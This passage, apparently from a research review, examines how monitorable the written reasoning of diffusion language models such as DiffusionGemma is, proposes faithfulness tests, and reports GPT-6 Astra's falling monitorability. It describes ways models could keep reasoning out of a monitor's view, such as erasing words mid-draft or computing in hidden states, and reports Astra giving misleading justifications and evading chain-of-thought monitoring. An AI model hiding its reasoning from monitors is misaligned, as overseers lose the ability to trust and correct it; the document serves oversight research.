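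However, the missing datasets narrow the conclusion. Three of the four remaining intervention datasets involve a hint to a factual question, and the fourth involves deference to a user's opinion. The comparison doesn't cover demographic bias or deliberately hiding dangerous knowledge. It also leaves out two of the three datasets from Scruples, where OpenAI found its own models very hard to monitor.

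Results from one hint test seem to carry over partly to others. When Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, monitorability scores for science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together, but mathematics scores followed them less closely. The missing AIME hint test is therefore a loss, though DAFT also includes some mathematics.

There is less reason to expect hint tests to predict how well a monitor would detect misbehaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares monitorability with how well models follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, and finds that the relationship depends on the evaluation. A model may readily mention a professor's suggestion because nothing discourages it, but one that has cheated or lied might have a reason to leave that out.

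Flaky Tools was meant to cover such a case. The researchers remove the chart from a question and check whether the model pretends to have read it. DiffusionGemma never did, which is good news about its behaviour, but it means the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect DiffusionGemma's lies if it told any.

OpenAI expects this problem to become more common as models behave better in tests. Tests of harmless behaviour would still work, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well they predict failures in real use.

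OpenAI's impossible coding tasks could help fill the gap, but the researchers who ran the DeepSeek hint tests rebuilt them from OpenAI's instructions and found that some were possible. One required a program of no more than 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one in 93, which the test would have counted as cheating. When the researchers counted only clear cheating with no reasonable excuse, the monitor's score on the tasks with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points. A change that large from relabelling alone could hide a difference between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one.

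### Shorter reasoning

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every monitorability dataset. Engels and colleagues expected this to lower its score, because OpenAI had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. If the shorter reasoning did put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage, the fact that it still matched Gemma 4 counts in favour of diffusion.

This argument depends on why the reasoning is shorter. The second stage of DiffusionGemma's training cut the length of its responses by almost half, but it may have removed mostly repetition, in which case a monitor would lose little. Longer reasoning also isn't always easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues found that letting models write more during training could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when the models performed better.

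The models also differ in ability, so it's harder to compare them fairly. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor. It therefore compared its own models at equal ability, running each at several lengths of reasoning. Engels and colleagues couldn't do this because developers can't set how much DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4 reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the same tests on a different pair of models, gives adjustable reasoning effort as one reason for choosing GLM-5.3-Flash as the comparison model.

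The raw comparison may be more useful, though, for a developer deciding whether to switch models. A developer who replaced Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma would get the shorter reasoning along with the new decoding method, and the monitor would have to work with that shorter reasoning.

### Many canvases

Engels and colleagues think the length of the responses may partly explain their result, because DiffusionGemma writes a long response as many canvases in reading order. At its average length on Google's reasoning tests, a response takes about 16 canvases. If the answer is in the last one, the model has finalised roughly 94% of the text before starting that canvas. The monitor can read a hint mentioned in the third canvas regardless of how the model writes the sixteenth. The tests therefore mostly examined the part of DiffusionGemma's reasoning that diffusion changes least.

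The result is therefore more relevant to long reasoning with today's canvas sizes than to short responses, such as a quick command from an agent. It would also become less relevant if developers made canvases large enough to hold a whole chain of thought. Engels and colleagues say monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower, and they propose new tests that fit in fewer than 256 tokens.

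The researchers who tested DiffusionGemma with letters and palindromes have some evidence about single canvases. They replaced part of the written reasoning with random tokens, held those tokens in place at every denoising step, and checked whether the answer changed. When the answer depended on the reasoning, the answer tended to settle after the reasoning. On other problems, the model settled on an answer before filling in the reasoning. Answers to harder problems tended to depend more on the reasoning.

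This pattern fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that difficult tasks force a model to write out its working, and it is more encouraging than LLaDA's tendency to answer first on the hardest problems. But the experiment covered a small set of puzzles and didn't include a monitor. The results also suggest that a monitor could be misled on easy decisions, where the explanation may come after the choice.

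### Habits inherited from Gemma 4

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Google converted DiffusionGemma from the final public version of Gemma 4, which had already learned to write out its reasoning before answering. DiffusionGemma's tendency to mention hints and name theorems may therefore come from Gemma 4 rather than from diffusion decoding.

Xiong and colleagues' results show why a habit of this kind could produce a good score. When training made their autoregressive models more monitorable, the main causes seemed to be more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. The models did not appear to rely more on their written reasoning. A model can therefore get better at mentioning a hint in its reasoning without relying more on that reasoning.

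The comparison is therefore better evidence about converting an autoregressive model than about diffusion in general. It is still useful because conversion costs much less than training from scratch, so developers may well choose it. But Engels and colleagues warn that the transparency they found could be a product of DiffusionGemma's particular training, and a converted model could lose the traits it inherited if its developer trained it much further to get good results.

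No independent group appears to have rerun OpenAI's tests on DiffusionGemma since June 2026. The researchers who repeated the cuts to its self-conditioning vectors say their results support its high monitorability, but they did not test how well a monitor performs.

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, so a better-controlled comparison could test the same weights in both modes. This would separate the effect of the decoding method from most of the effects of training. If monitorability fell only in diffusion mode, decoding would be the likely cause. If it was the same in both, inherited habits could still explain the high score, but a developer would know that diffusion decoding had not weakened those habits on the tested tasks.

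## Adapting faithfulness and monitorability tests to diffusion models

Most tests of written reasoning assume that the model wrote its text in reading order. If a calculation appears above an answer, the tester assumes the model had access to the calculation when it answered. With a diffusion model, a researcher who changes the text for a test has to choose a denoising step as well as a position in the text, and may have to stop the model from revising the change.

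The decoder's settings can also change the result. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, logged LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. They distinguished the step at which the answer commits from the earlier step at which the leading candidate for it stops changing. On 191 visual search questions, they ran the model with two block sizes:

| Block size | Candidate stops changing (of 64 steps) | Answer commits | Positions before the answer still blank when the candidate stops changing |
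|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens (the whole canvas) | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| 8 tokens | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

With small blocks, the log has no candidate for the answer until the decoder reaches the block that contains it, so the later figure doesn't show that the model worked out its answer later. A fair comparison has to keep the block size, canvas length, sampler and starting noise the same.

DiffusionGemma poses a further difficulty because it finishes a canvas in so few steps. Asaria and colleagues found that it keeps many tokens at once in a short, late burst, so a one-step gap between the reasoning and the answer means little. Its leading predictions, which exist at every step, are a better guide than the tokens it keeps.

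### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers test whether an autoregressive model needs all of its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with only the first tenth of the reasoning as it does with all of it, the rest was probably unnecessary.

For a diffusion model, the researcher instead stops at a chosen denoising step and fills every undecided position with the model's most likely token. Repeating this at each step, with the same prompt and starting noise, identifies the earliest step from which the answer stays the same as in the full run. If most of the reasoning is still blank or random at that step, the reasoning is probably post-hoc.

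Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured something similar on LLaDA-8B in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*. For grade-school maths problems that the model eventually got right, they recorded when the correct answer first became the leading candidate.

| Decoder | Correct answer has appeared by a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
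| The same, with "Answer:" added as a prompt | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

Adding a single label tripled the share of answers that had appeared by the halfway point. Reserving a place for the answer can therefore help to produce the early answers that the test is meant to detect. Yeom and colleagues also found this with their reserved answer letter.

These figures leave out wrong answers, so they miss the most worrying case for monitoring, in which the model makes a mistake early and then justifies it. They also count a correct candidate that the model drops and later returns to. Kim and Choi's measure avoids both problems by comparing each candidate with the model's final answer and requiring the match to hold from then on.

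A researcher can make both kinds of cut in a long response from DiffusionGemma. They can delete whole canvases from the end, as with an autoregressive model, and then stop partway through the canvas that contains the answer.

### Inserting errors

Another common test changes a step in the reasoning and lets the model continue. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted flawed steps halfway through the reasoning of autoregressive models. The models' internal activity stayed altered for several more steps in hard cases but soon returned to its original course in easy ones. This suggests that the decision depended less on the written reasoning in easy cases.

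In an autoregressive model, such an error can affect only the text after it, but on a diffusion model's canvas it can affect text on both sides. A model like DiffusionGemma may also overwrite the error. The researcher therefore has to pin the error by restoring it at every denoising step, and decide which other positions the model can change.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tried this in both directions on LLaDA-8B. For each of 500 factual claims, the model judged the claim true or false against supplied evidence and gave a short justification, all within 64 tokens.

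When Devasier held a wrong verdict fixed and let the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. A monitor could notice that contradiction. Most of the rest defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37% of all justifications) or invented facts (13%). Such defenses are what post-hoc reasoning looks like in this kind of test, although another language model classified the justifications.

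Devasier then fixed the justification, masked words in it such as "true" and "unsupported" that would give the verdict away, and had LLaDA generate only the verdict. LLaDA was right 97.1% of the time with justifications written by people, but only 57.3% with the flawed ones from the previous test. In one case, the evidence confirmed that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the US Supreme Court, but the flawed justification contained a made-up date for her confirmation, and LLaDA rejected the true claim.

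When a justification was already in place, LLaDA's verdicts clearly depended on it. In ordinary use, however, LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. Pinning text from the start therefore shows how a model would use the pinned reasoning, but not whether it used its own reasoning in a normal run. To learn that, a researcher also needs to know when the answer settles.

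Delaying the answer isn't a reliable test either. When Devasier made LLaDA write 90% of its justification before the verdict, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9% because errors in the justification overturned correct verdicts. But Yeom and colleagues found that a delay improved accuracy on maths. Whether written reasoning helps seems to depend on how much reasoning the task needs and how well the model writes it.

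### Replacing the reasoning with random tokens

The researchers behind the letter experiment combined a pinning test on DiffusionGemma with a record of when each answer settled. They used four kinds of problem: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains in which the model has to calculate something and then transform the result. For each problem, the method was:

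1. **Record a normal run.** Let the model answer freely and note the step after which the answer's tokens stop changing. The researchers took the median over five random seeds.
2. **Set a baseline.** Pin the model's own reasoning to the canvas at every step and let it fill in the answer.
3. **Damage the reasoning.** Replace a fraction of the reasoning tokens with random ones, pin these at every step too, and let the model answer again.
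4. **Count the flips.** Record how often the answer differs from the baseline, and average the rate over several fractions.

The result can be written as

$$\chi = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\Pr(a_f \neq a_0)$$

where $F$ is the set of fractions, $a_f$ is the answer with a fraction $f$ of the reasoning replaced, and $a_0$ is the baseline answer. Suppose an answer changes in 1 of 10 runs with a quarter of the tokens replaced, 4 of 10 with half, and 7 of 10 with three-quarters. Then $\chi$ is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.4.

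Pinning matters because DiffusionGemma learned in training to remove random tokens. Without pinning, the model could repair the damaged reasoning within a step or two, and the answer would seem not to depend on the reasoning.

The flip rate and the settling step are more informative together than separately:

| | Answer settles before the reasoning | Answer settles after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
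| **Answer rarely flips** | The reasoning is probably post-hoc | The model probably didn't need the reasoning |
| **Answer often flips** | The model can use such reasoning, but may not have done so in the normal run | The reasoning probably contributed to the answer |

LLaDA's fact-checking verdicts belong in the bottom left. DiffusionGemma's results mostly ran from the top left to the bottom right. Answers to problems rated harder flipped more often and settled later. The model became certain of its answer before its reasoning when the answer rarely flipped, and after its reasoning when the answer flipped often.

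However, the problem set was small, and three language models rated the difficulty. The problems were also of four very different kinds, so the pattern could reflect differences between trick questions and arithmetic more than difficulty.

Hard answers may also be fragile because a model is usually less certain of them. Any disturbance might then flip them, and the uncertainty would also make them settle later. Researchers could check this by damaging an equal number of tokens in a part of the text unrelated to the problem. Yeom and colleagues used a similar control when they delayed a reasoning token for as long as they delayed the answer.

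The self-conditioning vectors could undermine this test. If a researcher pins only the tokens, the model can still predict the original word at a damaged position and pass that prediction on through the vector. It could then rebuild some of the reasoning without it appearing in the text, which would make the answer look more independent of the reasoning than it is. A stricter test would also overwrite the vectors at those positions.

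### Resampling from a midpoint

With an autoregressive model, researchers can cut off the reasoning after a given sentence and generate many new endings. If nearly all of them reach the same answer, the reasoning up to that sentence had already largely determined it.

Engels and colleagues propose restarting DiffusionGemma from a denoising step instead. A researcher would save the canvas and the vectors at, say, step 5 of 14, then finish the canvas 20 times with new random draws. If 19 runs gave the same answer while the reasoning above it varied, the answer had settled by step 5 and the reasoning was probably post-hoc. Repeating the restarts with empty vectors would show whether the canvas alone determined the answer.

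Liao and Li (2026) ran a more elaborate test on masked models in *The Answer Is Not the State*. They tested LLaDA, Dream and a newer model, iLLaDA, on 150 multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. At step 20 of 32, they wrote evidence onto the canvas. At step 24, they blanked out part of the response and let the model fill it in again. The table shows average accuracy when the evidence was correct.

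| What the researchers reopened at step 24 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% |
| The answer only | 55.6% |
| The answer and the reasoning | 96.7% |

Old reasoning left on the canvas often led the models back to their old answer. A second try alone does not explain the gain, because accuracy with both parts reopened was only 33.6% when the models received no useful evidence. When they received false evidence, they chose the wrong answer it supported in 90.0% of cases.

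In a separate test, Liao and Li moved reasoning between runs. When a model with the correct evidence received reasoning from a run with false evidence, its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. Shuffling the transferred tokens made the drop much smaller, so word order mattered, not just which words were present.

The models differed when they had to write short answers instead of choosing a letter. With correct evidence, reopening the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy from 8% to 54% for LLaDA and from 4% to 67% for iLLaDA, but only from 65% to 66% for Dream. Dream's answers followed the new evidence even with the old reasoning still in place, which in this test would suggest that the reasoning has little influence on the answer.

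The opposite result doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning, however. LLaDA may have settled on an answer early and generated reasoning to fit it. That reasoning could still lead LLaDA back to the same answer when the answer is reopened at step 24, so this test also needs a log of whether the answer or the reasoning settled first.

### Planting a hint

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses hint tests with cues such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option. Each question has only two options, so a changed answer always moves towards the cued option or away from it. Hase and Potts also run a monitor that sees the answer but not the reasoning, as a baseline for measuring how much another monitor gains from reading the reasoning.

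These tests need only finished text, so Engels and colleagues could run OpenAI's versions on DiffusionGemma without redesigning them. But the scores don't show when a hint took effect. A researcher could measure this by running the prompts with and without the hint from the same starting noise, then logging the step at which the answers diverge and the step at which the hint first appears among the leading predictions for the reasoning. If the answer switched to the hinted option at step 2 and the model then filled in an argument that never mentioned the hint, the reasoning would be post-hoc and the monitor would have nothing to find. The researcher would need to repeat this with many samples of starting noise, because a difference in one pair of runs could be chance.

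Tests should also include both cues that favor an option and cues that argue against one. Hase and Potts trained autoregressive models to disclose when a cue had influenced them, which raised the monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an option. A converted diffusion model that inherited the tendency to disclose favorable cues might likewise fail to disclose unfavorable ones.

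### Asking the model to control its reasoning

A monitor is less trustworthy if the model can control what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid a certain keyword. Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often continued to break an instruction after their reasoning mentioned that they were breaking it.

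An autoregressive model has to avoid the keyword from the first token, because it can't change a word it has already written. DiffusionGemma could write the keyword, use it, and replace it before the canvas is finished, as it did with the 3 that became "Gold". Engels and colleagues suspect the model may have much more control over its written reasoning than ordinary reasoning models, and list this test among those they would like to see.

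A diffusion version of the test should score the finished reasoning as usual, then search the top predictions at every step for the keyword. If the word appears in the middle steps and disappears after the answer has settled, the finished reasoning is an edited account of how the model reached that answer.

The comparison also has to allow for reasoning length. OpenAI found that models had less control over their reasoning as it got longer, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning could raise its score even if diffusion made no difference. Running the same weights one token at a time, with reasoning of similar length, would help to separate the effect of diffusion from that of length. But OpenAI warns that following a harmless instruction is only a stand-in for whether a model with bad aims could hide them.

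### Answering without written reasoning

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, a monitor can't count on seeing how it did so. Researchers test whether autoregressive models can do this by asking for the answer immediately, which leaves the model one forward pass before it starts to write.

The same request gives DiffusionGemma up to 48 passes over its answer. It also leaves the rest of the canvas free, so the model could write some working there and later replace it with padding. Asking for the answer and then an explanation is no better, because the model can settle the explanation before the answer, as Yu and colleagues found with LLaDA.

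In a stricter test, researchers would pin padding to every position except the answer, clear the vectors at the pinned positions, and vary the number of denoising steps from 1 to 48. They would also keep the temperature constant, because it normally falls from step to step. If accuracy on long calculations rose with the number of steps, the model would be doing serial work that doesn't appear in the text. Its written reasoning on problems it could solve this way might then be post-hoc. Engels and colleagues suggest using problems that require many steps in a row, and measuring the longest tasks DiffusionGemma can complete without written reasoning.

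Google offers a configurable reasoning mode, which makes simpler comparisons easy. Kim and Choi compared a prompt that requested reasoning with one that requested only the letter of the answer, on the visual search questions:

| DiffusionGemma | Reasoning requested | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a usable answer | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy among usable answers | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 53.9% | 58.6% |

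DiffusionGemma scored higher without reasoning, almost entirely because more of its responses contained an answer the scoring program could read. The accuracy of those answers hardly changed. Finding an object in a picture also requires little step-by-step reasoning, so this result provides almost no evidence about hidden calculation.

### Tests that fit on one canvas

Engels and colleagues propose single-canvas tests in which the model would reason in fewer than 256 tokens, so that diffusion could affect all of its reasoning.

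Most existing questions produce responses that are too long. Even on school mathematics, DiffusionGemma averages 883 tokens, or four canvases. A researcher could ask for brief reasoning and discard any response that runs over, but this would tend to select easy problems, where DiffusionGemma's answers seem to depend least on its reasoning. The test would then understate how much the model relies on its reasoning in hard tasks. Good questions would need to be difficult but short to work through, like the chains in the random-token experiment. Brief agent tasks would also work, especially those that require the model to choose a command and justify it.

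For a fair comparison, Gemma 4, or DiffusionGemma writing one token at a time, would need the same length limit.

Another test compares responses with the reasoning and answer on the same canvas to responses with them on separate canvases. Suppose a response has 200 tokens of reasoning followed by a short answer, which would normally fit on one canvas. If the researcher closes the first canvas after the reasoning and starts another for the answer, the answer can no longer influence the reasoning. A higher monitoring score with the split would suggest that sharing a canvas makes the reasoning somewhat harder to monitor.

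### Giving the monitor the intermediate tokens

Engels and colleagues also suggest showing a monitor the leading predictions from each denoising step. They think this might even make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, because the monitor could see drafts as well as the final text. The obvious drawback is cost. For a canvas that takes 14 steps, the middle of DiffusionGemma's usual range, one candidate per position comes to

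$$256 \times 14 = 3{,}584 \text{ tokens}$$

which is 14 times the length of the finished canvas. DiffusionGemma's average response on Google's reasoning tests fills about 16 canvases. The table shows what a monitor would have to read for such a response, and the cost at $1 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens per canvas | Tokens per response | Cost per response |
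|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 256 | 4,096 | $0.004 |
| One candidate per position and step | 3,584 | 57,344 | $0.06 |
| Eight candidates per position and step | 28,672 | 458,752 | $0.46 |

These are minimum figures, since the monitor would also need labels for the steps and positions, and probabilities if it has to weigh the candidates. Reading one candidate per position is practical for an important task but would take a lot of compute if done for every request. Eight per position would exceed many models' context windows.

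Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out duplicates and tokens that resemble the final text. That would leave much less to read, but it could also remove evidence such as the 3 that disappears in the Fibonacci example. Recording a position only when its leading candidate changes would be safer. A developer could also run a low-compute probe on every canvas and send only the suspicious ones to a monitor that reads all the steps.

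Researchers could separately test whether the extra tokens help a monitor by giving it the same responses in three forms: the finished text alone, the text with its own intermediate tokens, and the text with intermediate tokens from an unrelated response. If the monitor did better only with the matching tokens, those tokens would contain useful evidence. If it did worse with both kinds, the length of the prompt would be the likely cause.

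### Why one kind of result cannot replace the other

Most of these tests measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer, and don't involve a monitor. The answer could change every time a researcher damages the reasoning, and a monitor could still fail to understand that reasoning or accept a false claim in it. A monitor could also catch every planted hint in explanations that had no influence on the answer because the model wrote them afterward.

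Li and colleagues, who ran the separate studies of code security and appeals to expert authority, propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about oversight. It would name the property they are claiming, say what material they examined, and mark each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor can catch DiffusionGemma misbehaving in short agent tasks. The statement might read:

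- **The reasoning influences the action:** assumed. The random-token experiment supports this for some hard puzzles, but did not include agents.
- **The reasoning reveals the misbehaviour:** unsupported. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test of this kind that Engels and colleagues ran.
- **The monitor recognises it:** unsupported, for the same reason.

A developer who has tested only for influence would have evidence for the first step but not for the other two.

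Li and colleagues also distinguish four levels of access: a model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, and the explanation that users see. A diffusion model's intermediate canvases fall between internal activity and raw reasoning, because they consist of tokens but aren't part of the response. Anyone can record them for LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma, whose weights are public. Mercury's customers don't even receive the raw reasoning, so only Inception can run most of the tests below on Mercury.

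| Measure | What it detects | Access needed | Run on a diffusion model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | An answer that settles before the reasoning | Predictions at every step | Yes, in related forms: LLaDA (Li, Zhou and colleagues) and LaViDa (Kim and Choi) |
| Order gap and backfill | Reasoning that commits after the answer | Log of commitments | Yes: LLaDA and Dream (Yeom and colleagues) |
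| Inserting errors | Whether the answer follows the reasoning, or the reasoning follows the answer | Control of the canvas | Yes: LLaDA (Devasier) |
| Random tokens in the reasoning | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning | Control of the canvas at every step | Yes: DiffusionGemma, on a small set of puzzles |
| Reopening or resampling from a midpoint | Whether the answer has settled, and whether existing reasoning holds it in place | Saved canvases, and vectors where the model uses them | Reopening: LLaDA, iLLaDA and Dream (Liao and Li). Resampling DiffusionGemma: proposed |
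| Planted hint, finished text | Whether a monitor can tell that a hint had an effect | Reasoning and answers | Yes: DiffusionGemma (Engels and colleagues) |
| Planted hint, logged by step | Whether the hint changed the answer before the reasoning | Predictions at every step | Proposed |
| Control of the reasoning | Whether the model can keep information out of its reasoning | Reasoning, plus predictions at every step to find erased words | Proposed; OpenAI has tested 13 reasoning models |
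| No written reasoning | Calculation that never reaches the text | Control of the canvas and the number of steps | Only a comparison of prompts: DiffusionGemma (Kim and Choi) |
| Monitoring on a single canvas | Loss of monitorability that long responses could hide | Reasoning and the limits of each canvas | Proposed |
| Monitor with intermediate tokens | Whether drafts reveal what the finished text omits | Predictions at every step | Proposed |

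## GPT-6 Astra and falling monitorability in other frontier models

A developer testing a diffusion model needs a reasoning model to compare it with, but the leading reasoning models are also becoming harder to monitor. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Press reports about its design describe extra passes through the network's layers, not diffusion, so it gives an idea of how far monitorability can fall without diffusion.

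### What fell in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. OpenAI used the suite of tests that Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma, plus some additions, and compared Astra mainly with its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

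| Measure | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Monitor reads only the chain of thought | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths |
| Monitor reads the reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths |
| Monitor reads only the actions and outputs | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | Higher, at 60.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%) |

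At medium reasoning effort, Astra's monitoring scores were lower in almost every test. OpenAI plots these scores against the length of the reasoning, so no single percentage describes the fall. The gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer. Most of it arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed.

Reasoning length only partly explains why Astra is harder to monitor. In a set of health questions that tests whether a patient's opinion sways the answer, Astra remained harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol even when their reasoning was equally long. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. LLaDA can produce a similar mismatch by writing an explanation after it has committed to an answer. Astra's result suggests that a model can give a misleading justification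 even without diffusion decoding.

The improvement in action-only monitoring is partly real, because Astra's final answers mentioned some hints more often. But in another test, Astra scored better only because it hid a forbidden action less well than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The clearer actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning, since the monitor that read everything also did worse.

The most striking change is Astra's control over its reasoning. When OpenAI asked it a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. But that question required little more than recall, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument may therefore still hold for tasks that require written reasoning, but fewer tasks now seem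 to require it.

OpenAI justified the release partly by pointing to better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Tests that score actions are better evidence. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

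In November, OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

The week Astra launched, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that improved the model's performance but might have made its reasoning less transparent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites this report for the claim that Astra is a looped Transformer, a design that repeats layers before producing each token.

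OpenAI disputes the report. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). TNW also noted that people on both sides of the argument co-wrote the July 2025 paper on monitorability.

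Redwood Research quotes a later, more specific answer from Pachocki, who said that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much Astra could loop but doesn't rule out looping. A network with as many layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice without exceeding the limit, and one with fewer layers could loop more times.

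In its system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not drive the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. It makes no similar statement there about why Astra can do more without written reasoning. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought when grading the model.

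Experiments on small looped models provide weak evidence against looping as the main cause of the fall in Astra's monitorability. That fall came mostly from shorter reasoning, but when Wang and colleagues gave the Ouro models more loops, the length of their reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks. Across 32 comparisons, changes in length had no significant correlation with changes in monitorability. However, Astra is far larger than the Ouro models and had different training, so looping could have affected it differently.

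OpenAI's published measurements establish that Astra became harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Press reports claim that Astra uses looping, but OpenAI disputes this, and the idea that looping caused the fall is a further inference. Astra's weights are not public, so outsiders can't inspect the model to settle whether it uses looping or whether looping caused the fall.

### Looped and full-bandwidth designs compared with a canvas

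A looped Transformer lengthens the hidden calculation before each token, but the model still has to write that token before starting the next one. In August, *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a design that removes this requirement.

In an ordinary Transformer, only the token just written returns to the bottom layer. A token from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information. The internal top-layer state from which the model chose that token contains thousands of numbers.

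A full-bandwidth Transformer returns the top-layer state along with the token:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the input to the bottom layer, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top-layer state and $e_t$ is the vector for the token just written. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry from the hidden state reaches the bottom layer. If an entry is 2.0 and the token's value for it is 0.25, the bottom layer receives 0.5.

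In the example of Ana's coins, an ordinary model that has written "3" passes only the "3" back to its bottom layer. A full-bandwidth model could also pass back a half-finished calculation of the 7. A monitor would see nothing unusual, because the model still writes ordinary text.

Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The full-bandwidth models matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while the feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each token. The full-bandwidth models also tended to write shorter reasoning, which the researchers treat as preliminary evidence that some of the reasoning took place in the hidden state.

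The table compares four designs, each with 60 layers and a 2,000-token response. It counts layers, not individual operations, and excludes prompt processing.

| Design | What returns to the bottom layer | Longest unreadable path | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | The written token | 60 layers | Every token |
| Looped Transformer, four loops | Internal state during the loops, then the written token | 240 layers | Every token |
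| DiffusionGemma-style model, 12 denoising steps | Canvas tokens and self-conditioning vectors | 720 layers if people can't read the vectors, about 60 if they can | Every canvas of 256 tokens |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | The written token and the top-layer state | 120,000 layers | The end of the response |

DiffusionGemma's path is much shorter than a full-bandwidth model's because its vectors start empty on each canvas. The vectors are also easier to interpret because each is built from a list of token probabilities. Researchers have no such list from which to rebuild a top-layer state.

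Training adds to the difference. Wang, Cai and colleagues let gradients flow back through the hidden states, so these states don't count as readable under Redwood Research's rule for NLS depth. Redwood Research is especially concerned about scaled-up full-bandwidth Transformers because they could keep reasoning in unreadable states throughout a very long text.

Pachocki's statement is ambiguous when applied to this design, because "depth of the computation graph" could mean the depth of one pass or the longest path between readable tokens. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that full-bandwidth feedback does not change how the total depth of decoding grows, since an ordinary Transformer also works through one token after another. But with full-bandwidth feedback, a long calculation no longer has to pass through readable tokens. Pachocki's statement would therefore rule out full-bandwidth feedback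 over long responses only if he meant the longest path between readable tokens.

Depth is also a poor predictor of the monitoring results so far. By Pachocki's account, Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, yet its monitorability fell substantially. If people can't read DiffusionGemma's vectors, its opaque serial depth in normal use is about 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's, yet Engels and colleagues found no clear fall in monitorability. The two pairs of models differ in size, ability and training, so this doesn't show that depth is harmless.

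### Better pretraining and less written reasoning

In November, OpenAI published a study of possible causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which Pachocki co-authored, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. According to the Russian business publication Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

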